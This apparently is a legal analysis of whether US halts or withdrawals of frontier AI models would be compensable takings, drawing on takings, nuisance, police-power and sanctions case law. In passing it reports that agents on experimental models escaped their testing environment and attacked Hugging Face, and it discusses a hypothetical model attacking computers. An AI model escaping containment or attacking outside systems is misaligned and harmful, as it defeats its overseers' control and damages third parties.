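The Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that a restriction which removes all economically beneficial use of land is automatically a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the owner's intended use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later South Carolina banned permanent building on them. The Court accepted a finding that the ban had made the lots worthless.

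Order B wouldn't meet this test, because it leaves the developer with technology worth $3 billion. The Court acknowledged in *Lucas* that an owner who loses 95% of a property's value may get nothing, while one who loses all of it is paid in full. An owner with a 95% loss could still try the more flexible test for partial losses. To use the *Lucas* rule, the developer would have to define its property narrowly, as the right to sell access to this one model, and the Court has usually refused to divide property this way.

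The rule may not apply to AI models. The justices said in *Lucas* that owners of personal property, meaning anything other than land and buildings, ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless, because the state has traditionally had a high degree of control over commercial dealings. In *Horne* the Court repeated the remark without endorsing or rejecting it. Lower courts haven't settled the matter, and the judges in the tobacco case disagreed about it. Musser nonetheless treats total loss as the first test that a court would apply to a regulation of AI trade secrets.

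The remark in *Lucas* applies "at least" to property whose only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. A developer might argue that the remark doesn't cover its weights, because it can also use them internally, for instance to write code or help design the next model. But if the halt order allows such internal use, the developer hasn't lost everything and the rule doesn't help it. The argument works only against an order that forbids all use of the weights, including to build a successor.

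In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a federal ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including old ones they had acquired legally. The Supreme Court found no taking. The traders could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them, and the Court described lost future profits as a "slender reed" on which to base a takings claim. A government lawyer would argue that a halted developer has likewise kept its property and lost only one way of profiting from it. The developer could answer that selling access is by far the most valuable use of a commercial model, but the traders could have said much the same about selling their objects.

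### How large is the loss, and compared with what?

Courts decide most claims about restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court found no taking because the owner could still run the station as it had for decades and could transfer some of its unused building rights to nearby sites. The justices considered the economic impact of the restriction, how much it interfered with the owner's investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. They gave no formula for weighing these factors, so results are hard to predict.

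A court judges the economic impact by comparing what the owner lost with what the owner had. In *Penn Central*, the Court compared the loss with the whole site rather than treating the airspace above the station as separate property that the city had taken completely. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), the size of the loss depended on which property the Court used for the comparison. A family owned two adjoining lots on a river and wanted to sell one, but local rules treated the two as a single lot. Considered alone, the lot they wanted to sell had lost almost all its value, but the two lots together had lost less than 10%. The Court considered how the law treated the land, its physical characteristics, and whether one lot made the other more valuable. It treated the lots as one property and found no taking.

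Nobody knows how judges would apply these considerations to AI models. The developer would argue that the model is the relevant property, because the order names it and it has its own price and customers. *Lucas* offers some support, because the Court criticised as extreme a state court's approach of comparing an owner's loss with the value of its other holdings in the neighbourhood. The government would reply that a developer's models aren't really separate. They share data, code, chips and engineers, and one model is often the starting point for the next or, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for two products at once.

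A court might well choose something between the model and the whole company, such as all the products built on the same underlying model. If those products were worth $20 billion, Order B would have destroyed 35% of their value, compared with 70% of the model's and 14% of the company's.

Courts have reached different results on losses of more than 70%. The Supreme Court found no taking in *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), where zoning had cut the value of land by about 75%. It also found none in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), where a ban on brickmaking in part of Los Angeles reduced the value of a brickmaker's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, by his own estimate. Owners have done better in the courts that hear claims against the federal government. In *Florida Rock Industries v. United States* (1999), the Court of Federal Claims found a taking where the refusal of a permit to mine limestone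 in a wetland had reduced the land's value by 73%. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), the Federal Circuit compensated a family for a 77% loss on a flock of turkeys.

Courts have mostly rejected takings claims over smaller losses. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the Federal Circuit held that an 18% loss was too small to be a taking and said it knew of no case that had found one for a loss below 50%. The Supreme Court also rejected a takings claim in *Concrete Pipe* (1993), where a company had to pay a pension fund an amount equal, by its own calculation, to 46% of its shareholders' equity.

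| Loss compared with | Order A: 90-day suspension ($600 million) | Order B: permanent withdrawal ($7 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The halted model ($10 billion) | 6%: probably far too small | 70%: could go either way |
| The model's product family ($20 billion, assumed) | 3%: probably far too small | 35%: probably too small |
| The whole company ($50 billion) | 1.2%: probably far too small | 14%: probably too small |

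The developer's chances under Order B therefore depend largely on persuading the court to compare the loss with the value of the model alone. Under Order A, the claim would fail even if the court accepted that comparison.

### Temporary halts

The developer under Order A might instead divide its property by time. It earned nothing from the model for 90 days, so it could claim that the government had taken all use of the model for that period. *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* (1987) would help only if the developer could show that the order was a taking. In that case, a flood had destroyed a church's camp for disabled children, and the county banned rebuilding in the canyon. The Supreme Court held that if a restriction amounts to a taking, the government must pay for the time the restriction was in force, even if it is later lifted. The justices didn't decide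 whether the ban was a taking, and a California appeals court later held that it wasn't, partly because the county was trying to protect lives.

The Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that a temporary ban on using land is not automatically a taking. A planning agency had stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Owners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that period and that this was automatically a taking under *Lucas*. The Court ruled six to three that judges must consider the whole life of the property, including the years after a ban ends, and must apply the *Penn Central* test to temporary bans. The majority added that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

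The government would rely on this case to defend almost any suspension of an AI model. Order A is far shorter than the Tahoe ban, and Anthropic's 18 days are shorter still. The developer's best answer is that the Court's reasoning fits land better than software. The majority said that a temporary ban can't make land worthless, because the land recovers its value once the ban ends. An AI model may never recover its value, because competitors release better models in the meantime. Few customers would pay the original price for a model that had been off the market for three years.

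The hypothetical shows roughly when this begins to matter. At $200 million a month, a suspension would have to last 25 months before lost earnings reached half of the model's $10 billion value. A halt as long as the Tahoe ban would cost $6.4 billion, or 64% of that value. These figures assume that the model earns as much after the suspension as it did before. If the model lost value quickly, a much shorter suspension could cost the developer most of what it was worth. A court might treat such a suspension as a permanent withdrawal if the developer had good evidence of the lost value, such as sales figures for older models after competitors overtook them.

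### What the developer could reasonably expect

Under the second *Penn Central* factor, courts consider whether the owner invested in the reasonable belief that the government would allow what it has now forbidden. According to *Monsanto*, a company in an industry that has long attracted public concern and heavy regulation has little reason to expect no further rules.

The developer could say that AI was not such an industry when it invested, since American companies needed no licence to release a model at home and the June order had no precedent. Its argument would be stronger if officials had tested its model and approved the release, as they reportedly did with Fable 5. The government's strongest reply is that developers have known about the dangers for years and have often described them publicly. Anthropic said in June that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. A company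 that asks for such a power can hardly claim that it didn't expect the government to have it, though it may not have expected how officials would use it.

Developers that start training models now do so with notice of the June order, which weakens their claims but doesn't necessarily defeat them. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that would bar anyone who acquires property after a restriction is in place from challenging it as a taking. Under such a rule, a government could avoid paying future owners just by announcing restrictions early enough.

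In April 2024, Congress required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the American market. TikTok argued that this took its property without compensation. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim in December 2024, reasoning that the law didn't cause a total loss because ByteDance could still sell the business or spin it off. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge and didn't consider takings.

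Defenders of an uncompensated ban have argued that ByteDance should also lose under *Penn Central*. They think a court should consider whether the government has traditionally regulated for the same purpose and whether the company should have expected this kind of measure. Governments have long restricted trade for national security, banned imports and exports, and forced monopolies to sell parts of their business. ByteDance had known since President Trump's executive order in 2020 that the US government might act against TikTok. The ban's defenders also think that a lack of reasonable expectations should outweigh even a total loss, because otherwise the government would owe the most money when it banned something completely, however predictable the ban was.

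This reasoning would help the government defend a halt based on national security, particularly one that applies to foreign users. The government has often banned exports of American software and technology for security reasons. Companies have mostly challenged those bans on free speech or due process grounds, so there is little case law on takings. The comparison is weaker for an order that stops an American developer from serving American customers. Such a developer has no foreign owner to make it suspect, and Order B wouldn't let it recover some of its money by selling the model to a buyer the government trusted. Allowing such a sale would considerably weaken the developer's claim.

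### The character of the order

The third *Penn Central* factor is the vaguest. The Court said it would find a taking more readily when the government physically invades property than when it adjusts the burdens of economic life for the common good. A halt order is closer to the second, so this factor favours the government.

The developer would reply that the order doesn't spread any burden, because it falls on one company. Harlan made this point about the gold mines, which he contrasted with wartime controls on prices and rents that affected almost everyone. A letter to a single developer is even more selective, and it can look arbitrary if competitors continue to sell models with the same weakness. Anthropic's tests of older models would be useful evidence here. The government could answer that the owner of Grand Central also complained of being singled out, and that the Court rejected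 the complaint because the city had protected more than 400 landmarks under one general scheme. That answer would be stronger for an order issued under an AI statute that applied the same standards to every developer than for a letter to one of them.

The government would also stress that it acted to protect the public. Two Federal Circuit decisions about poultry show that this argument carries great weight but doesn't always win. In *Yancey*, the government had imposed a quarantine to stop a deadly strain of avian influenza. The Yanceys' turkeys were healthy, but the family could no longer sell the eggs to hatcheries in other states and had to send the flock to slaughter at a loss. The court found a taking. In *Rose Acre Farms v. United States* (2009), the government had traced salmonella outbreaks to a company's farms and stopped it from selling eggs from infected henhouses as table eggs.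 The company lost its claim. Its financial loss was much smaller, at about 11%, and the restriction was aimed at eggs that might make people ill.

A halted developer would try to show that its model was more like the Yanceys' turkeys, and that officials had stopped a safe product because of a general fear of the technology. The government would need evidence about that particular model, such as a successful attack on its safeguards or harm it had already caused. Anthropic and the government disagreed on this point in the June dispute.

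## Does an emergency or a security threat remove the US duty to pay?

A government that halts a dangerous model might argue that it owes nothing, however much the developer has lost. Government lawyers have four arguments for this, which they often conflate. Under the necessity defence, the government need not pay for property it destroys to avert an imminent public disaster. Under nuisance law, owners have no right to use their property to harm others, so the government takes nothing when it stops them. Some courts hold that the government owes no compensation for any use of its police power. Courts have also rarely made the government pay for measures that protect national security or control foreign trade.

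The strength of these arguments depends on the kind of halt. The government might switch off a model that is already attacking other people's computers. It might withdraw a model because of a safety flaw that the developer considers minor, as happened in June. Or it might ban all training runs above a certain size as a precaution, before anyone has built the models it fears.

### Necessity

In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), firefighters had demolished a building that was not yet burning to stop a fire from spreading. The Supreme Court held that the city owed the owner nothing. The Court was applying Massachusetts law, but judges have since relied on the decision in takings cases.

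The Court applied the same principle to war in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). As the Japanese advanced on Manila in December 1941, the US Army requisitioned the oil companies' terminals there and blew them up as enemy troops entered the city. The Army later paid for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. Chief Justice Fred Vinson reasoned that the companies would have had no claim if the Army had destroyed the terminals after retreating. In a footnote, he recalled that the Lord Mayor of London refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down in 1666 for fear of liability, and half the city then burned. Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black dissented. They agreed that the Army could destroy the terminals but thought the public should bear the loss.

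The defence is much weaker when the government takes property to use it. In *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1851), an Army officer in the war with Mexico had forced a trader to take his wagons and goods along with the troops. The Court held the officer liable for the loss because only an "immediate and impending" danger could justify this. Vinson distinguished the case because the Army had taken the trader's property to use it, whereas in Manila it only wanted to keep the terminals from the enemy. A government that halted a model in an emergency and then used it for military purposes would therefore probably have to pay.

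The Federal Circuit limited the necessity defence in *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013). During wildfires in northern California in 2008, the Forest Service deliberately burned trees on and around private land to deprive the fires of fuel. The owners said the wildfires would never have reached their land, and valued the 1,782 acres of timber they lost at about $6.6 million. A lower court dismissed their claim because it thought necessity covered any effort to fight a fire. Judge Benson, writing for the appeals court, disagreed and said the government has to show an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually necessary. Only about 2% of the surrounding national forest was burning at the time, and Benson thought it would be "a remarkable thing" if the government could burn private timber without paying when burning its own would have worked just as well.

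The owners had won only the right to continue their lawsuit. The trial court later refused to decide the case without a trial because the sides still disagreed about how imminent the danger was and whether the government had alternatives, according to Midpage's case summary, *TrinCo Investment Company v. United States*.

Necessity would be a good defence for switching off a model during an attack, at least until the attack was under control. After that, the government would need another reason to keep the model offline. If the emergency lasted ten days of the hypothetical developer's 90-day suspension, the defence would cover about $67 million of the $600 million loss.

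If the flaw is disputed, the government would have to prove that the danger was real and that no milder measure would have dealt with it. The developer of a model like Fable 5 could point to Anthropic's tests of older models and to the filter that later blocked the technique. The government might compare the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the model with the Army's fear of losing the oil terminals, but in that case the enemy was already entering Manila.

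A precautionary ban on training would almost certainly fail the *TrinCo* test, because the necessity defence has never covered dangers that the government has time to legislate about. The ban's supporters may believe that action will come too late if the government waits for an imminent danger. That could be a good reason for the ban, but it would not satisfy the test.

### Nuisance

The government doesn't need an emergency to stop a nuisance. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the state banned brewing after a brewer had legally built his brewery. The building was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else. The Supreme Court found no taking, because a state doesn't take property when it validly forbids a use that harms public health, morals or safety. The brewer lost at least 75% of the building's value, slightly more than the 70% loss that Order B causes.

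The Supreme Court went further in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928). Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a fungus deadly to nearby apple trees. The cedars harmed only people with orchards, but apples were an important industry in the state. The cedars' owners could keep the timber, but the state did not pay them for the lost value of the living trees or of their land. The Court upheld the order without deciding whether the cedars were a nuisance under existing law. It reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice one kind of property or the other and could choose to save the more valuable one.

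Justice Antonin Scalia narrowed this reasoning in *Lucas*, the case about beachfront lots. He objected that a legislature can describe almost any restriction as preventing harm, so the exception to the rule on total losses covers only uses that the law already prohibited. One of his examples was a nuclear power plant found to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could order the plant's removal without compensating the owner, even though the owner had built it lawfully before anyone knew about the fault.

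To decide whether existing law forbids a use, a court considers how much harm the use does, how valuable it is to society and how easily the owner could avoid the harm. It also considers whether others in the same position may continue the use, though Scalia allowed that new knowledge can make a previously lawful use unlawful. On remand, South Carolina's courts found nothing in existing law that would have stopped Lucas from building houses.

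Order B doesn't cause a total loss, so the government could still cite *Mugler* and *Miller* as part of the more flexible *Penn Central* test, without proving that the model was a nuisance under older law.

The government's case is easiest when a model is attacking computers. Breaking into other people's systems was illegal before anyone built such a model, so no developer had a right to let its model do it. But this argument justifies only as much of the halt as is needed to prevent the harm. If a filter could make the model safe, the developer could argue that nuisance law forbade only the unfiltered version.

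The disputed flaw is a harder case, because a product is not automatically a nuisance just because somebody might misuse it. A court would weigh the value of the model's lawful uses against the seriousness of the flaw. The developer's tests of competing models would help it here too, because they suggest that others were allowed to sell similar products.

Training alone usually harms nobody outside the data centre. Courts can stop a nuisance before it happens, but they generally require strong evidence that the harm is coming. The government's evidence improved in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident would help the government justify stopping a developer that tests its models carelessly. It is weaker evidence that every training run above a given size is a nuisance,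 including runs by developers with better safeguards.

### The suits against frontier developers

A California court may soon have to consider whether developing frontier AI is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

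The suit relies only partly on nuisance. The caption of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names a single statute, California's law against unfair business practices. Plaintiffs can use that law to challenge a business practice that breaks another law, and here the nonprofits use public nuisance as the other law. They allege that the companies' practices create a public nuisance through past incidents and the harm they may cause in future, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that include building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers'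 control. No court has ruled on these claims.

If the nonprofits won, the developers would have difficulty claiming compensation for the injunction itself. Private groups would have obtained it by proving that the companies broke the law, and no agency would have decided to sacrifice the companies' property for the public. In *Stop the Beach Renourishment* (2010), four Supreme Court justices thought a court can take property by abolishing an established property right, one vote short of a majority.

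A victory for the nonprofits would matter more in later cases. If California's higher courts held that frontier development was already a public nuisance under established law, a government that halted a developer there could argue that the company never had the right it claims to have lost. A ruling that deploying agents that hack outsiders is a nuisance would help the government in the case of the attacking model, but would do little to justify a ban on training. A ruling based only on the unfair-practices statute would also help less, because the test in *Lucas* depends on older principles of property and nuisance. Scalia added that courts must apply those principles in an objectively reasonable way, so a state could not avoid paying by having its judges invent a new kind of nuisance.

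If the suit fails because the nonprofits had no right to bring it, the court will resolve little about whether frontier development is a nuisance. A decision that it is not a nuisance would help developers, though a legislature could still regulate frontier development.

California's suit may produce a more useful ruling. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, also filed in November, asks the court to make OpenAI end a public nuisance. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face, so the state can cite harm that has already happened. It also alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and missed signs that agents had escaped. Even if a court accepted these claims, its ruling might not address developers that contain their models properly.

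A lawsuit can also slow a developer without a court order. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, although the judge had not ruled. OpenAI would probably find it hard to claim compensation for a pause it chose itself.

### The police power and innocent owners

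The police power covers far more than nuisances and emergencies. Governments also use it to inspect restaurants, limit building heights and arrest suspects. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, but said the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food had been sound. The case was about fair procedure rather than takings, but it suggests that officials may act quickly against dangerous goods and still be liable later for a mistake.

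Some governments argue that they never owe compensation for using the police power, and recent cases about police raids have tested this argument. In July 2020, an armed fugitive hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and flattened a fence, causing about $50,000 of damage. Baker's insurer refused to pay. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. It rejected the city's claim to a complete exemption and held instead that the city owed nothing for damage that was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people.

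The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal. In a statement in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024), joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the question serious and unresolved. The city would have had to pay if it had demolished the house to build a park, and Sotomayor wondered why Baker alone should bear the cost of protecting her neighbours. She also distinguished the older cases about fires and war. The destruction in those cases was inevitable because the property would otherwise have been lost to the fire or the enemy, whereas the damage to Baker's house was necessary but not inevitable.

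A halted model is like Baker's house in this respect, since the model would have kept earning money if the government had done nothing. But the house was not dangerous, and a developer whose model is itself the source of the danger has a much less sympathetic claim.

The federal appeals courts disagree about how far the police power protects the government:

| Court | When police action damages or withholds property | What this could mean for a disputed safety flaw |
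|---|---|---|
| Federal and Seventh Circuits | The takings clause does not apply | The developer could lose even if the flaw was minor |
| Fifth Circuit | No payment if the action was objectively necessary in an active emergency | The government would have to show an emergency |
| Ninth Circuit | No payment if the action was lawful and reasonably necessary | The government would have to show that the halt was reasonable |
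| Fourth Circuit | No automatic exemption | The ordinary takings tests would apply |

The Ninth Circuit adopted its rule in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), after police fired tear gas into a print shop during a 13-hour standoff with a fugitive. In October 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear that case and two others. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) quotes a new statement in which Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, said that few of the lower courts have explained where an exception for the police power comes from.

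The Federal Circuit's rule matters most for a federal halt order. In *AmeriSource Corp. v. United States* (2008), prosecutors had seized an innocent wholesaler's medicines as evidence against somebody else and kept them until they expired. The court held that the government owed the wholesaler nothing. An AI model can also lose its value while it is suspended.

Still, the Federal Circuit has not always rejected claims because the government acted for public safety. It held that the Yanceys were owed compensation for their turkeys despite the quarantine, and in the *Rose Acre* egg case it weighed the company's loss against the risk of salmonella instead of dismissing the claim at once. Exempting every use of the police power is also hard to reconcile with *Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon*, in which the Supreme Court first recognised regulatory takings, because the law in that case was an ordinary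 use of the police power to protect homes from collapsing into mines. Such an exemption would leave few regulatory takings.

The government would therefore have a strong police power argument in any of these courts against the developer of a model that was carrying out an attack. If the model's flaw were disputed, the result could depend on which court heard the case and how literally it applied its own rule. A general ban on training resembles zoning more than a police raid, so judges would probably use the *Penn Central* test and treat public safety as one consideration. Musser thinks emergencies and public health might also justify making frontier developers share information about their safety tests without compensation, but he expects only litigation will settle the question.

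### Closures during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, state governments closed gyms, bars, salons and many other businesses to slow the spread of COVID-19. Owners across the country brought takings claims and nearly always lost. A developer whose model is suspended is in much the same position as the gym owners, who kept their premises and equipment but couldn't sell access to them.

Courts gave several reasons for denying compensation for public health restrictions. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court relied on *Tahoe-Sierra* and held that a temporary closure to protect lives was not a taking. In *State v. Wilson* (2021), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that businesses had no constitutional right to compensation for reasonable public health restrictions. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), the Fifth Circuit rejected a salon's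 claim because the closure hadn't deprived the owner of all economic use of its property.

A group of Michigan gyms got a little further when a trial judge let their claim proceed, but the state's appeals court reversed that decision in *Gym 24/7 Fitness v. Michigan* (2022), even though the gyms had been shut for about six months. The closure was temporary, applied to gyms generally and served public health. Landlords have had more success against the federal eviction moratorium, which required them to keep housing tenants who weren't paying rent.

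Some business owners sought damages without relying on the takings clause. North Carolina's constitution protects people's right to enjoy "the fruits of their own labor", and in *Kinsley v. Ace Speedway* (2024) the state's supreme court let a racetrack seek damages under that provision. The track also claimed officials had singled it out because its owner had criticised the governor's restrictions. The court decided only that the case could continue. The federal Constitution has no such provision, so the decision would not directly help a developer halted by the federal government.

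The COVID-19 cases would most help a government that bans all training above a threshold, particularly for a limited time. Such a ban would apply to every developer, as the closures applied to every gym. But state officials closed businesses when people were already dying of a known disease, whereas a precautionary ban would rest on a prediction. A court might be less tolerant of such a ban if it lasted for years.

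A single developer ordered to withdraw its model could more easily distinguish its case from the closures. A gym usually reopened to compete with other gyms that had also been shut, while a suspended developer loses customers to competitors that never had to stop. But if its model were already attacking people, a court would have an obvious reason to treat the developer differently from its competitors.

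### National security and foreign trade

The government can restrict foreign trade without showing that a danger is imminent, and courts rarely question the President's judgement about foreign threats. A developer could accept that judgement and still seek compensation, as the oil companies did in *Caltex*, but most owners who have tried this in sanctions cases have lost.

In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American engineers lost well-paid jobs in Libya when President Reagan banned Americans from working there. The Federal Circuit held that the government had not taken their employment contracts, so they received no compensation. In *767 Third Avenue Associates v. United States* (1995), New York landlords who lost rent after sanctions closed Yugoslav government offices also received none.

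*Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002) is even closer to the suspension of an AI model. The Treasury had frozen the assets of a Cypriot businessman because it considered him an agent of the Libyan government. His options to buy shares in an American company expired while the freeze prevented him from exercising them. The Federal Circuit found no taking, even though the freeze had made the options worthless, because national security measures often upset contracts and expectations without creating a right to compensation.

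These decisions would help the government defend an export control order such as the June directive. Few takings decisions concern export licences, so this is an inference from sanctions cases and import cases such as *Buttfield*. The argument would also cover only lost foreign income. If the hypothetical developer earned 40% of its income abroad, that would be $240 million of the $600 million it loses under Order A. The two sides would still dispute who caused the loss of American customers, which accounts for the other $360 million.

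A security justification adds little when a model is already attacking computers, because the government has better arguments. It could matter a great deal for a precautionary ban on training, because of an older dispute about nuclear fuel. In the 1970s, with the government's encouragement, a group of companies built a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to reprocess used reactor fuel by extracting its plutonium and uranium. In 1977, President Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing, because he feared that plutonium would help other countries build nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ended the plant's licensing proceedings.

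In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988), the Federal Circuit held that the government owed the companies no compensation. They had never received permission to operate the plant, and the court reasoned that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. Carter had acted to prevent a future danger, and the plant had not yet harmed anyone.

A government that banned large training runs would probably cite this case before any of the decisions about fires or police raids. The developers' best answer is that the nuclear companies always needed a licence, while AI developers did not. That argument would be much weaker for anyone who started training after a licensing law passed.

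## How would a US claim be brought, and how much could it yield?

If the federal government halts a developer, the developer must seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. Nobody can sue the United States for money without its consent, which Congress gave for takings claims in the Tucker Act of 1887. The act, now codified as *Claims against United States generally*, covers claims "founded either upon the Constitution" or upon federal statutes, regulations and contracts. A judge decides the case without a jury and must follow the Federal Circuit's decisions on permits, police seizures and sanctions. A permanent fund pays judgments against the government, so a developer that wins doesn't have to wait for Congress to vote the money.

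### When to sue

Under Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, an owner has six years to sue from the day the claim first accrues. A claim accrues once all the events that fix the government's alleged liability have happened, as the Court of Federal Claims explained in *Samodovitz v. United States*. For the June 12 directive, that was probably the day the letter arrived, so Anthropic could sue until June 2032.

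A developer is more likely to sue too early. In *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2025), federal officials had told a California water district to leave more water in a river for steelhead trout or seek a permit. The district sued without applying for one. According to a case note on the blog Inverse Condemnation, the Federal Circuit held that the officials had only restricted the district's use of the water, so its claim had to wait for a final decision on a permit. A developer that receives a letter requiring a licence, as Anthropic did, may also have to apply and be refused before it can claim a regulatory taking, unless it can show that applying would have been pointless.

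Owners whose property is physically taken don't have to wait to sue. In *Modern Sportsman v. United States* (2025), another bump stock case, the Court of Federal Claims agreed with the Texas judge in *Lane* that an order to destroy property can be a physical taking. A developer ordered to delete its weights could therefore probably sue at once.

### Why the takings clause rarely stops an order

Most developers would rather keep selling their model than sue for its value years later. The takings clause seldom helps them keep selling it, because the clause allows the government to take property as long as it pays. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said that there is "no basis to enjoin" a taking when the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation afterwards.

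An owner has a better chance of an injunction when compensation is doubtful. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills, and the government argued that the companies could sue for money instead of seeking an injunction. The Supreme Court replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for an unlawful seizure, and that the damages would be hard to measure. It then upheld an injunction because the President had exceeded his powers.

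A developer can ask a federal district court to set aside a halt order because the agency lacked the power to issue it, or because it violated free speech. But the developer usually can't pursue that case and a compensation claim at the same time. Section 1500 of title 28 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has a related case pending in another court. Congress passed the original rule after the Civil War, in response to Southerners who sued the United States in one court and its officials in another over cotton the government had taken. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that two cases are related if they rest on substantially the same facts, even if the plaintiff asks for different remedies.

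In *Ministerio Roca Solida v. United States*, the rule barred a religious group's compensation claim because the group had sued in two courts over a federal project that diverted water from its land. Under *Tecon Engineers v. United States* (1965), an owner can avoid the bar by filing the compensation claim first, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether *Tecon* is right. A cautious developer would therefore challenge the order first, then claim compensation after that case ended but before the six-year deadline.

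A developer would have to sue differently if a state or city ordered the halt. *Knick* lets an owner sue a local government in federal court as soon as it takes property without paying. States are harder to sue. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), landowners blamed the state for flooding their property. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), Texas argued that they couldn't sue under the federal civil rights statute because a state is not a "person" under it. The Supreme Court sent the case back so the owners could use a procedure that Texas law already provided, and didn't decide whether the takings clause itself gives owners a right to sue. A developer halted by California would therefore probably have to claim under California's own procedure.

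### The trap of authority

A taking has to be an authorised act of the government. If an official seizes property without authority, courts may treat the seizure as the official's own wrong, for which the United States owes no compensation. A developer that proves a halt order unlawful might therefore lose its right to compensation. *Darby Development Co. v. United States*, a case about landlords, has made this much less likely.

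In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered landlords not to evict tenants who had declared that they couldn't pay because of hardship. The tenants still owed the rent. Congress extended the order by a month, and the CDC then renewed it several times. In August 2021, the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the order take effect. The CDC had relied on a 1944 public health statute that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court said it "strains credulity" to believe that the statute authorizes an eviction ban.

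A group of landlords had claimed compensation in July 2021. The government had spent months defending the order as lawful, but it now argued that the CDC had lacked authority to issue it and so couldn't have taken any property. Judge Armando Bonilla of the Court of Federal Claims agreed and dismissed the case in May 2022.

The Federal Circuit reversed his decision by two votes to one in August 2024. Judge Sharon Prost wrote that, for the purposes of a takings claim, an unlawful act is still authorised if officials acted within the normal scope of their duties and Congress had not explicitly prohibited it. Stopping the spread of disease was within the CDC's normal duties. The agency had misread its statute in good faith, and several judges had accepted its reading. Congress had also extended the order and provided more than $46 billion in rental assistance. Prost objected that the government's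 argument would let officials occupy private property, resist the owner's attempts to remove them for months, and then refuse to pay because they had no authority to be there.

The majority also held that the landlords had properly alleged a physical taking, because the order forced them to house people they could otherwise have evicted. It compared the landlords to the California farmers in *Cedar Point*, who had to admit union organisers.

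Judge Timothy Dyk dissented. He argued that only Congress can commit public money, so an agency that exceeds its statute can't create a debt for the United States. He relied on *Hooe v. United States* (1910), in which the owners of a building received nothing for a basement that a federal agency had occupied, because Congress had limited the rent. Prost read *Hooe* more narrowly, as a case about an explicit limit. Dyk added that the landlords could have sought an injunction but never tried. He also warned that liability on this scale, which he put at more than $50 billion, would deter legitimate programmes.

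In June 2025, the full Federal Circuit refused to rehear the case. Judge Raymond Chen supported the refusal but asked the Supreme Court for guidance on the authority requirement, because every takings claim has to meet it. In September, the Solicitor General asked the justices for until November 3 to decide whether to appeal (*Application for a Further Extension of Time*, 2025). The government did not file by that date, as Poist (2025) reported in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, written for a landlords' association that had once been a party to the case.

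The case then returned to the Court of Federal Claims, and the two sides began to negotiate. By May 2026, more than 1,500 owners had joined and hoped to recover up to $1.5 billion (Casey, 2026, *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments*). By September, there were more than 2,600 owners, and the two sides were discussing, but had not finalized, a payment of about $1 billion, compared with the $26 billion the owners originally sought (CRE Daily, 2026, *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600*).

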